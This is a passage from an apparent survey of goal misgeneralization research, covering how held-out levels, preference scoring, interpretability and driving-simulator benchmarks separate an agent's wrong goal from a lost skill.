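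*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the football work, treats this kind of diagnosis separately from training on difficult levels. A found level can't serve both purposes, because once the agent has trained on it, success there may mean only that the agent has learned what to do in that level and similar ones. Designers who want to repair an agent and then test the repair can set aside some of the found levels before retraining, or run a new search against the repaired agent. The set-aside levels should differ from the training levels by more than a wall or two, particularly if the training method edits levels as ACCEL does.

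A level can also lose its held-out status without entering training, if it is used to choose the training settings. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* tested its agents on several hand-made mazes, but it had chosen the training settings using the average return on three of them, SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, though no agent trained in them. The paper added four more kinds of maze for testing, including a rotated Labyrinth, and results on these are better evidence of generalization.

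### Training in stages

Many AI systems train in stages, and a later stage can change behaviour on tasks that it doesn't include. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows this in a model built to contain 20 competing policies, each of which answered only some of six types of question. One policy answered only types A, D and F. After further training on 4,800 questions of those three types, with a reward for correct answers, the model followed only that policy. Accuracy on A, D and F rose to about 60%, while accuracy on the other three types fell to 0, although they required the same abilities. Because the researchers had put the policies there, the result shows that later training can select such a policy, but not how often ordinary models contain one.

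Brown and Young studied agents without this preparation. Their mazes had 8 by 8 squares, and an agent earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. There were 12 possible goal objects, each a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained one agent for each object, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in total, with 3 million training steps per stage. For later work they added 190 agents that had trained with an irrelevant second object in view, bringing the total to 298.

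The 276 test pairs also included objects with a colour (green) or a shape (circle or hollow diamond) that had never been a goal.

### Scoring preferences

To summarize the choices, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each object gets a score $V$, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches object $A$ before object $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

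Suppose an agent reaches a red cross before a red ring in 76% of episodes, and the red ring before a black ring in 76%. Scores of 200 for the red cross, 0 for the red ring and −200 for the black ring fit both results. They also predict that the agent will reach the red cross before the black ring in 91% of episodes, even though that pair wasn't used to set the scores. If the agent instead usually reached the black ring before the red cross, its choices would form a cycle, which no set of scores could fit.

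Some episodes ended with the agent reaching neither object. The scoring counts this outcome as another competitor with a fixed score of 0, so a negative score means the agent tends to leave that object alone. Most objects had negative scores on average.

The 89.7% accuracy on held-out pairs from the first section covers all of the roughly 298 agents but excludes pairs where the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other. Excluding these near-ties is reasonable, but accuracy would presumably be lower with them included.

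The scores don't distinguish an agent's preference for an object from its ability to see it. Black objects had the least influence on what agents pursued, but the maze walls are also black. An agent that had trouble picking out a black ring would fail to pursue it as reliably as one that had learned to ignore it.

### What remains from an earlier goal

Agents usually favoured shape over colour, but this depended on the object. The agent trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained only on a red diamond had a strong preference for red and a weak one for diamonds.

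Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Nothing in the second stage had penalized these preferences, because no blue diamonds appeared in it. A held-out test designed around the red cross alone would miss these preferences, so testers need to know an agent's earlier goals and include those objects in the test.

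When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature developed less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already do fairly well in the second stage by heading for red things, so it had less to gain from learning the shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

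### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature it has. Its value to the agent is

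$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ sets how easily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one affects another. The more valuable an object is, the more likely the agent is to reach it.

Simulated training raises the value of the current goal until it levels off at $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. If no other object is present and training runs to the end, the numbers change from $w$ to

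$$w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi .$$

The fraction contains the gap between the goal's current value and its final value. If an earlier training stage has already made the goal valuable, the gap is small and little changes.

A simplified case reproduces the main findings. In it, all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and it starts at 0 and levels off at 1 with training. Training on a red diamond then gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamonds. A red cross is now worth 0.5 because it is red, so a second stage of training on it adds only another 0.5, split between red and crosses.

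| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The shared colour gains value, the old shape keeps its value, and the new shape gains half the value it would have gained without the earlier stage. After training on the red diamond and then the red cross, this simplified agent would value a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it would prefer its old goal to its current one.

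The real model has 57 fitted constants, shared by all 298 agents. According to these constants, crosses are by far the easiest feature to learn and black is the hardest. Red is easier to learn than diamonds, which matches the red-diamond agent's preference for colour.

Brown and Young measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. They compared the model with versions that ignored part of the training history.

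| Method | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model fitted only to agents with one goal could predict much about agents with two. Predictions were clearly worse when the model used only the last training stage, so the earlier goal matters. Ignoring the order of the stages made hardly any difference on held-out histories. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture them. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reach an error of 0.092, so the model has room for improvement.

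The evidence comes from one training algorithm, one kind of network and one random seed for each training history. Brown and Young argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for running each only once. But the 512 white-line agents described in the previous section differed only in their seeds, and one of them had an unusual, strong preference that couldn't have been predicted from its training history alone.

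### Testing one proxy or mapping many preferences

The experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Brown and Young address different questions. A corner-maze test is designed around an intended goal and a suspected proxy, so a mouse that passes up reachable cheese for the corner has clearly failed. Varying $\alpha$ shows how much the training mix has to change to prevent that failure. But the test levels reflect someone's guess about which proxy the mouse learned, and a mouse that had instead learned to avoid long corridors might pass most of them.

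In the two-object mazes, often neither choice is wrong. An agent trained on a red cross can choose between a blue cross and a red ring, and nothing in its reward determined which it should prefer. The scores show how its goal extends to new objects, and the designers must decide whether that is acceptable. These tests can reveal unsuspected preferences, such as one for an object from an earlier stage of training.

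Brown and Young put objects in random places, so a preference for one corner of the maze would not show up in the scores for colours and shapes. Maps also require many more episodes as features are added. Testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each takes 27,600 episodes per agent, and adding three sizes to the colours and shapes would raise the number of pairs to 2,556. Scores can reduce the number of episodes needed, because they predict many pairs from a sample. Designers could use a sample to find the strongest unexpected preferences, then build a larger set of levels where each one conflicts with the intended goal.

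## How can a wrong goal be told from a lost skill?

An agent can do badly on a distinguishing level because it pursues the proxy goal or because it can't cope with the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the moved-coin experiment and showed two levels where their trained agent failed. In one, it ran to the right-hand end and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in view behind it. In the other, it stayed on the left, in front of some monsters, and never got near the coin. The agent got no reward in either run. The first failure looks like a wrong goal, but the second could just as well come from a lack of skill at dealing with monsters.

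Average collection rates are no clearer. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A bot that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it 55.50% of the time. The agent may have occasionally gone for a coin, which would explain the 3.63-point difference. It may also have survived longer than the bot and run into more coins by accident, an explanation Armstrong and colleagues find plausible.

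Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it missed the coin on altered ones. This distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost skill only if the altered levels require the same skills as the ordinary ones. That is a reasonable assumption when the coin is moved, but other changes need a more direct test.

### Does the behaviour have an aim?

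The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give compares two explanations of a run. An "agent" has a goal and acts to reach it. A "device" follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, with no goal behind it. (Laurent Orseau, one of the co-authors, had developed the idea earlier with others.) If $\tau$ is the trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in the run, its probability under each explanation is

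$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$. The $\eta$ terms are prior weights, which the researchers choose before seeing the run. Under this definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy earns a low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs. The researchers can also rank the reward functions, because the weight of $R$ after the run is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

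Langosco and colleagues worked this out for a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each possible goal is to reach one particular square. An agent takes the best step towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random step otherwise. The calculation averages over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so that clumsy agents count too. A device detects only what kind of square lies ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and looks up its action in a table. The researchers didn't take the runs from trained networks but constructed four kinds themselves:

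| Run | How the researchers made it | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from a new start, unless they meet the one memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
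| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the log columns means a better explanation. For the capability failure, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of a device. The misgeneralizing policy and the robust one are both classified as agents, and only the reward distinguishes them.

This is an easy case, since the failing policy mostly wanders at random. The verdict also depends on what the devices can do. Suppose a policy runs ten squares to the right across the open grid. A quarter of all device tables have "right" as the action in front of an empty square, while at most 20 of the 400 or so goals, the squares in the same row, make "right" the only best step every time. The device explanation is therefore favored by at least about five to one, even though the run is a perfect example of "move right". A table this small couldn't time jumps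 around enemies as CoinRun agents do, but a larger one could.

In a realistic environment, nobody can list every goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable. They mention that a more realistic way to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is to train an agent on each $R$ and see which runs it produces. At about 30 hours of processor time per agent, training on 400 goals would take 12,000 hours, and someone would still have to estimate the probability of each run.

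### Could the agent have done the intended task?

The misgeneralizing policy in the grid always heads for the same square, and nothing shows that it could have gone anywhere else. Shah and colleagues would want evidence that it could, because they attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise they call it a failure of capability. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording the prompt, for a language model, or further training on a small amount of data.

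They illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by weighting three features, which are cost, number of stops and whether any part is at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which fit her past choices equally well, and then books her an expensive night flight. "Quick tuning" here means changing the three weights directly. This would be enough to make the assistant book what Alice wants, so it has the capability and its goal has misgeneralized. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

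A neural network has no such short list of meaningful weights, and Shah and colleagues call the question of what quick tuning can achieve "thorny". A comparison with learning from scratch could also mislead. A trained CoinRun agent would probably learn to collect moved coins much faster than an untrained network, even if it had to learn what a coin looks like, if only because it can already run and jump. A better comparison would be with an agent trained on the same levels with invisible coins, which would have the same running skills but no chance to learn about coins.

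### Scoring the same run under the proxy goal

An easier test is to score each run twice, once by the intended goal and once by the suspected proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this for agents that, in training, rarely encountered levels where the goal and the proxy reward different behavior. On those levels, the agents got a low return by the intended goal but a high return by the proxy, so they had kept their skills.

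Suppose the warehouse robot faces a parcel and a red door at opposite ends of the building, and random driving reaches each in 5% of runs. A robot that reaches the parcel in 5% of runs but the door in 94% has kept its driving skills. If it reaches each in only 5% of runs, it may have lost those skills, or it may be pursuing something the test doesn't score.

Some shortcuts leave no proxy behaviour to score once the cue is removed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents trained on the video game Pong, where the opponent's height on the screen follows the ball's with a correlation of 99.6%. The agents easily beat this opponent, but they can't return the ball when the opponent is hidden, which looks like a lost skill. To find out whether the agents track the opponent instead of the ball, a tester would have to keep the opponent visible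 and move it independently of the ball.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill separately from preference in their small mazes by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent averaged 4 steps and a random one 96. Most agents trained on a yellow line stayed quick when tested with a red or green line and a yellow gem, but some became much slower when the line was blue, so a preference score for those agents would mean little.

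Average step counts can also mislead. An agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck for the full 500 in the rest can average 200, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this. A low average doesn't prove that an agent can see its target, either. Some of their agents averaged only 38 steps when both objects were invisible, so those agents must have had an efficient way of searching.

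### When the actor and the critic disagree

The permeable wall in CoinRun changes the level without requiring a new skill. The trained agent passed through it all 114 times. If those runs were independent, an agent that stopped or turned back even 3% of the time would likely have done so at least once. A confused agent would probably have behaved less consistently.

The critic's estimates, by contrast, peaked around step 35 in a typical episode, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. Training teaches the actor to seek states the critic rates highly, so a tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall or return to it. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an actor could learn the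 wrong goal even from a critic whose estimates were right.

The 114 runs don't show that the actor has a goal at all, though, because a simple device would also continue to the right.

### What if the agent cannot see the coin?

An agent might run past a moved coin because it never learned to detect coins away from the end wall. It didn't need to during training, because running right was enough. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. If so, the agent lacks a perceptual skill, and the case looks more like a capability failure.

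Much of the behavioural evidence also fits a lost skill. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, but an agent that ignores coins and one that can't see them would both do this. In the line-and-gem maze, shrinking the picture erased the red line about half the time. Consistent preferences like those Brown and Young found don't settle the question, because an agent that never noticed black objects would also choose consistently.

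*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the two kinds of failure overlap. It concerns agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target is itself a skill, because the agent must know whether and how it could get there. An agent that judges targets poorly may adopt a bad one, so a lack of skill can produce a wrong goal.

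The best answer comes from looking inside a network. Mini and colleagues studied the maze agent that had trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region and sometimes did not go to the cheese when it was elsewhere. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By visual inspection, the team found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position, wherever it was.

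They then checked whether these channels affected behaviour. In 200 mazes, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely action at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding place in the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more reliably, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it.

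This agent seems to detect cheese that it doesn't pursue. Two results count against the other possible explanation, that the network represents distant cheese only weakly. First, the agent sometimes ignored the artificial signal as well, although Mini and colleagues had set its strength themselves. Second, they computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it, which should strengthen the signal, had no effect.

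However, this agent had to find cheese among up to 25 squares in training, so it needed to learn what cheese looks like. An agent whose cheese was always in one square didn't need to, and the standard CoinRun agent didn't need to learn what a coin looks like. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall had a strong effect, and occasionally the coin did too. The actor and critic share most of their network, so the agent probably detects coins to some extent, but such maps are hard to interpret.

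Armstrong and colleagues offer another kind of evidence from CoinRun. They used a proprietary method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", which works as follows:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels and record which situations led to a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones to produce two candidate reward functions. One turned out to favour the right-hand end and the other the coin.
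4. Show a person an image that scores highly on each, and have the person choose.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of both functions collected it in 65.42%. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

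The extra training was light, at only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps. This suggests that the standard agent was close to being able to collect moved coins, as Shah and colleagues require. It doesn't show that the agent could detect coins before the extra training, because the function that recognized them came from a separate analysis of images. The agent may have learned to detect them during those 100,000 steps. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't report how quickly an agent with no experience of coins would have learned. They say that ACE used no new reward information, but a person chose between two reward functions, and that choice is arguably a small amount of it.

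### What remains a matter of definition

Suppose someone proved that a CoinRun agent's network couldn't detect a coin in the middle of a level. Its goal would still have misgeneralized under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it acts purposefully and gets little reward. For Shah and colleagues, the answer would depend on how quickly the agent could learn to detect the coin, and they don't specify how quick is enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new setting, so that it doesn't fail merely because it lacks capability. Whether this excludes the CoinRun agent depends on which task it has to be capable of.

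Experiments can show whether a network detects the coin and how much practice it needs to start collecting it, but not where to draw the line between a goal and a skill. Whether the failure is called a wrong goal or a lost skill matters little for predicting what the agent will do, because it will run skilfully past the coin either way. The label matters more for claims about what the agent "wants", and a study that makes such claims should include some evidence that the agent can perceive what it ignores.

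### Measuring what no skill looks like

An agent can only lose a skill it once had. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should compare an agent's return with that of a random policy, measured by the same procedure. Without that comparison, a return of 3 could mean modest competence or none.

Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, with six training runs per game. Each agent then played held-out levels under two rules for choosing actions. The policy network outputs a probability for each action, and the program either draws an action at random according to those probabilities ("sampling") or always takes the most likely one ("greedy" selection). The table shows the average held-out returns for five of the games.

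| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same networks on the same levels scored 5.1 times the floor with sampled actions but below the floor in all six runs with greedy selection. No general correction is possible, because greedy selection did better than sampling in FruitBot and made little difference in StarPilot.

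Keshari suggests that greedy selection can commit an agent to an action that is only slightly more probable than the others, and then repeat a failing sequence that random play would eventually escape. For example, an agent without memory might face a wall and give "forward" a probability of 40%, higher than any other action. Under greedy selection, it pushes forward, sees the same picture and pushes forward again until time runs out, whereas with sampling it would soon do something else.

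Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. If a network splits a 60% probability of "left" evenly between three equivalent actions, at 20% each, and gives "up" 25%, greedy selection picks "up". Keshari tested this by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, but the Miner agents still scored below the floor. The repeated failing action is therefore the more likely cause, though the study didn't isolate it.

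A random policy collects the coin in about a third of CoinRun's easy levels. Because the coin is always at the end of these levels, the policy also reaches the end in about a third of them, and a tester who scores runs by the proxy "reach the end" needs to allow for that. Even a return above a random policy's may not show much skill. The sampled CoinRun return of 5.72 is only slightly above the 5 that Procgen's designers assign to a trained policy that can't see the screen.

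Results on the game Heist show how a missing skill could be mistaken for a wrong goal. After 25 million training steps, agents averaged 6.94 on training levels, well above the floor of 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, slightly below the floor of 3.15. Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests from Heist and trained on 100,000 levels. If someone trained on only 200 levels, reversed the ratio of keys to chests and saw a low return, they might blame key-hoarding when the agent could in fact hardly play any new level.

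These agents had less training than usual, mostly 8 million steps instead of 25 million. Agents whose policies favor one action more strongly should depend less on the rule for choosing actions. But in the longer Heist runs, greedy selection still put the held-out return below the floor.

Keshari also read the evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of the kind of agent in this study. In nine of the eleven, the test code doesn't set this explicitly but inherits a default or reuses the routine that collects training data. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, and the projects treat training and test levels alike.

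Reusing a network under a different action-selection rule can give misleading results. Suppose one team reports a return of 5.93 for a Miner agent that samples its actions. Another team alters the levels to separate two cues and tests the same network with greedy selection, the default in its own code. The return could drop to about 0.60 even if the alteration had no effect, and the team would conclude that the agent had lost its skill. If the agent repeated one action against a wall, it might even appear to be pursuing something on the other side.

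Six of the eleven projects report test scores as running averages over recent episodes during training. The network is still changing at that point, so each average covers several versions of the policy. If some versions went for the coin and others ran past it, the average would look like that of an agent with mixed preferences, even if no single version had them.

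## What do held-out towns test in driving simulators?

Researchers who train driving models usually hold out whole towns rather than seeds. The practice dates from *CARLA* (2017), in which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced an open-source driving simulator of the same name. It came with a training town, Town 1, with 2.9 km of roads, and a test town, Town 2, with 1.4 km. A level here is one route through a town, together with its weather and traffic.

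Most of the driving models below are trained to imitate an expert's recorded driving. No reward defines the intended goal, so the goal is whatever the expert was trying to do, which is roughly to reach the destination, stay in lane and avoid collisions. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learning system, so it applies to these models too.

### The original two-town test

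Dosovitskiy and colleagues set four tasks. The car had to drive straight to a destination, make one turn, follow a longer route through empty streets, or follow such a route among other cars and pedestrians. A planner supplied a command at each junction, such as "turn left". The team trained its models in four kinds of weather and kept two others for testing. The two towns and two sets of weather made four test conditions, and each task had 25 episodes in each condition. An episode counted as a success if the car arrived within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h.

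The team tested three systems: a modular pipeline with separate components for vision, planning and control; a network that imitated about 14 hours of human driving; and a system that learned by reinforcement over the equivalent of 12 days. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on the hardest task, the one with traffic.

| Condition | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
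|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, familiar weather | 77 | 83 | 7 |
| Town 1, new weather | 89 | 82 | 2 |
| Town 2, familiar weather | 24 | 38 | 2 |
| Town 2, new weather | 44 | 42 | 4 |

New weather made almost no difference to the imitation network, but the new town cut its success rate by more than half, even though the routes there were about half as long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The reinforcement learner had the smallest gap between towns, five percentage points, because it drove very poorly in both.

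An episode counted as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it ran red lights or broke speed limits on the way. Collisions were recorded but did not end the episode. A policy that aimed to arrive safely could therefore have earned the same success rate as one that aimed only to arrive. In familiar weather, the imitation network hit another car every 0.59 km on average in Town 2, compared with every 3.26 km in Town 1.

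### A near-perfect score by 2019

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, both compile later results from Town 2. These are the success rates on the task with traffic:

| System | Familiar weather | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network (2017) | 38 | 42 |
| CIRL, imitation followed by reinforcement learning (2018) | 41 | 62 |
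| CAL, which estimates quantities such as the distance to the car ahead (2018) | 64 | 64 |
| CILRS, a deeper imitation network (2019) | 66 | 90 |
| Learning by cheating (2019) | 99 | 100 |

Chen and colleagues reached the top scores by training in two stages. They first trained a teacher network that was given a map with the true positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The teacher then supervised a student network that had only a forward-facing camera. Unlike a fixed set of recordings, the teacher can supply an answer for any situation the student drives into, and for every possible command at once. On Town 2's empty streets in new weather, the student completed all of the routes, while a camera network trained directly on the expert's recordings completed 20%.

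The test had become too easy by then. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), who built CILRS, point out in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that the test mostly measured lane keeping and 90-degree turns. Their replacement, NoCrash, keeps the two towns but fails any episode with a collision above a set force. In Town 2, with dense traffic and familiar weather, CILRS succeeded in 38% of NoCrash episodes and Chen and colleagues' student succeeded in 89%.

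Even that 89% depended on the version of the simulator. After an update changed the graphics and the pedestrians' behaviour, a retrained student managed 51%. But CARLA's own autopilot, which uses the simulator's internal state, managed only 60%, so the traffic had probably become harder for any driver. On empty streets in new weather, by contrast, the student succeeded 70% of the time, while the autopilot and the teacher both succeeded every time. The student had learned to drive from the teacher and differed from it mainly in having to use a camera, so most of its failures there were probably perception errors.

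### What changes in a new town

Town 2 differs from Town 1 in its road layout, buildings, textures and shadows. The traffic rules, the commands and the types of situation the car meets stay the same. Other cars follow the same simple program, and the vehicles and pedestrians in both towns come from the same library of 16 vehicle and 50 pedestrian models.

As with new Procgen levels, a lower score in a new town doesn't show which change caused the drop. Also, running 25 episodes in a single test town, Town 2, gives some idea of how well a model handles different routes there, but not of how well it would drive in a third town.

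In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) found that results can differ widely between held-out towns. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in Towns 5 and 6 and tested them in Towns 3 and 4, with six fixed routes per town, clear weather and no other traffic. Each agent learned to predict what would happen next and practised driving within its own predictions. The main version was also trained to predict the visual content of future camera images, and was penalized for features that revealed which training town it was in. It completed 85.6% of episodes in Town 4 and 36.6% in Town 3. The plain version completed 33.4% in Town 4 and 5.3% in Town 3.

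Khanzada and Kwon excluded data from the test towns, Towns 3 and 4, from training, fine-tuning and model selection. Every 10,000 training steps, they ran the current network on 20 episodes in the training towns, and they kept the version with the highest success rate there, breaking ties by the lower collision rate. After repeating this for five random seeds, they ran 60 episodes per seed in each test town.

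An average over a town can hide large differences between routes. An agent trained with randomly altered images completed 29.5% of episodes in Town 3, but it succeeded 98% of the time on one route, 74% on another, and never on the other four. Low collision rates can also mislead. One variant had no collisions in Town 3 because it drove at less than 1 km/h and never reached its destination.

These agents also got no route commands. The simulator measured success against a path that the agent couldn't see, so at a junction with several plausible exits, the agent had no information about which one to take. An agent that took the wrong exit failed even if it then drove perfectly, so that failure wouldn't be evidence of a wrong goal or poor driving.

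### Steering at the next target point

Many newer CARLA models get *target points* instead of turn commands. Target points are coordinates along the route, in the centre of the lane and about 30 m apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained a version of the TransFuser model with each kind of input in six towns and tested both versions on 16 routes in Towns 2 and 5. The version with turn commands completed 56% of the average route and strayed far off course 0.86 times per kilometre, while the version with target points completed 84% and never strayed far off course.

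Imitation models tend to drift, because a small steering error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the next error is likely to be larger. Target points correct this drift. The expert's path always runs through them, so the network learns to steer towards them, and each one brings the car back to the middle of the lane. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the network planned a path to the nearest target point.

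The same habit is dangerous when the next target point lies around a corner. TransFuser and another leading model, TCP, sometimes planned a path that cut the turn and crossed into the oncoming lane. Testing in held-out towns did little to reveal this problem, because the simulator puts target points in the centre of the lane in every town, and the habit raised scores in the unfamiliar ones.

Cutting the corner could reflect a wrong goal or a missing skill. "Steer at the next target point" works well as a description of a proxy goal, because it fits the training data and predicts where the car will go when the point and the road lie in different directions. There is also evidence that the network had detected the road. TransFuser draws an overhead map of the road as a side task, and this map was quite accurate in a scene where the car cut the corner.

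But the part of the network that steers may not have been able to use that information. Jaeger and colleagues suspect a step that averages the image features over all positions, which discards where things are. When they replaced it with an attention mechanism that keeps positions, route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera cut those collisions to 0.10. The original behaviour looks like a wrong goal, but it may well come from a missing skill, because a network that can't use the shape of the road to steer can't follow the road instead of the point.

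Jaeger and colleagues combined these and other changes in a new model, TransFuser++, which completed an average of 99% of each route in Towns 2 and 5. But they had compared their design options on the same 16 routes, so the two towns were not strictly held out.

### Predicting the expert better and driving worse

Another shortcut can pass a test on held-out recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating an expert. Its images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the expert's braking very well because the expert keeps braking for a while after the light comes on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained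 on images without the dashboard learns to watch for the pedestrian.

The problem also arises without a brake light, because a car's recent movements show what its driver has just been doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from other researchers' experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which two otherwise identical networks learned to drive, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without.

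| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history was better at predicting what the expert did but worse at driving. Its collision counts varied widely between runs, but the other driving measures were also worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in Pong when they displayed the previous action on the screen. Held-out recordings can't expose the shortcut, even if they come from a new town, because the expert is still driving in them.

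Codevilla and colleagues describe a version of this in CARLA, which they call the *inertia problem*. When a car in the training data is standing still, at a red light for instance, it almost always stays still in the next moment. The network learns to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble setting off again. A town test would count a stalled car as a failure, because the model drives the car during the test. But the car can stall just as easily in Town 1, and then the gap in scores between the two towns wouldn't reveal the problem.

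Causal confusion is better described as a missing skill than as a wrong goal. The network with the dashboard view can't tell when to brake, but its behaviour isn't directed at any outcome that an observer could name. Saying that its goal is to keep doing what it has just done is close to saying that a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

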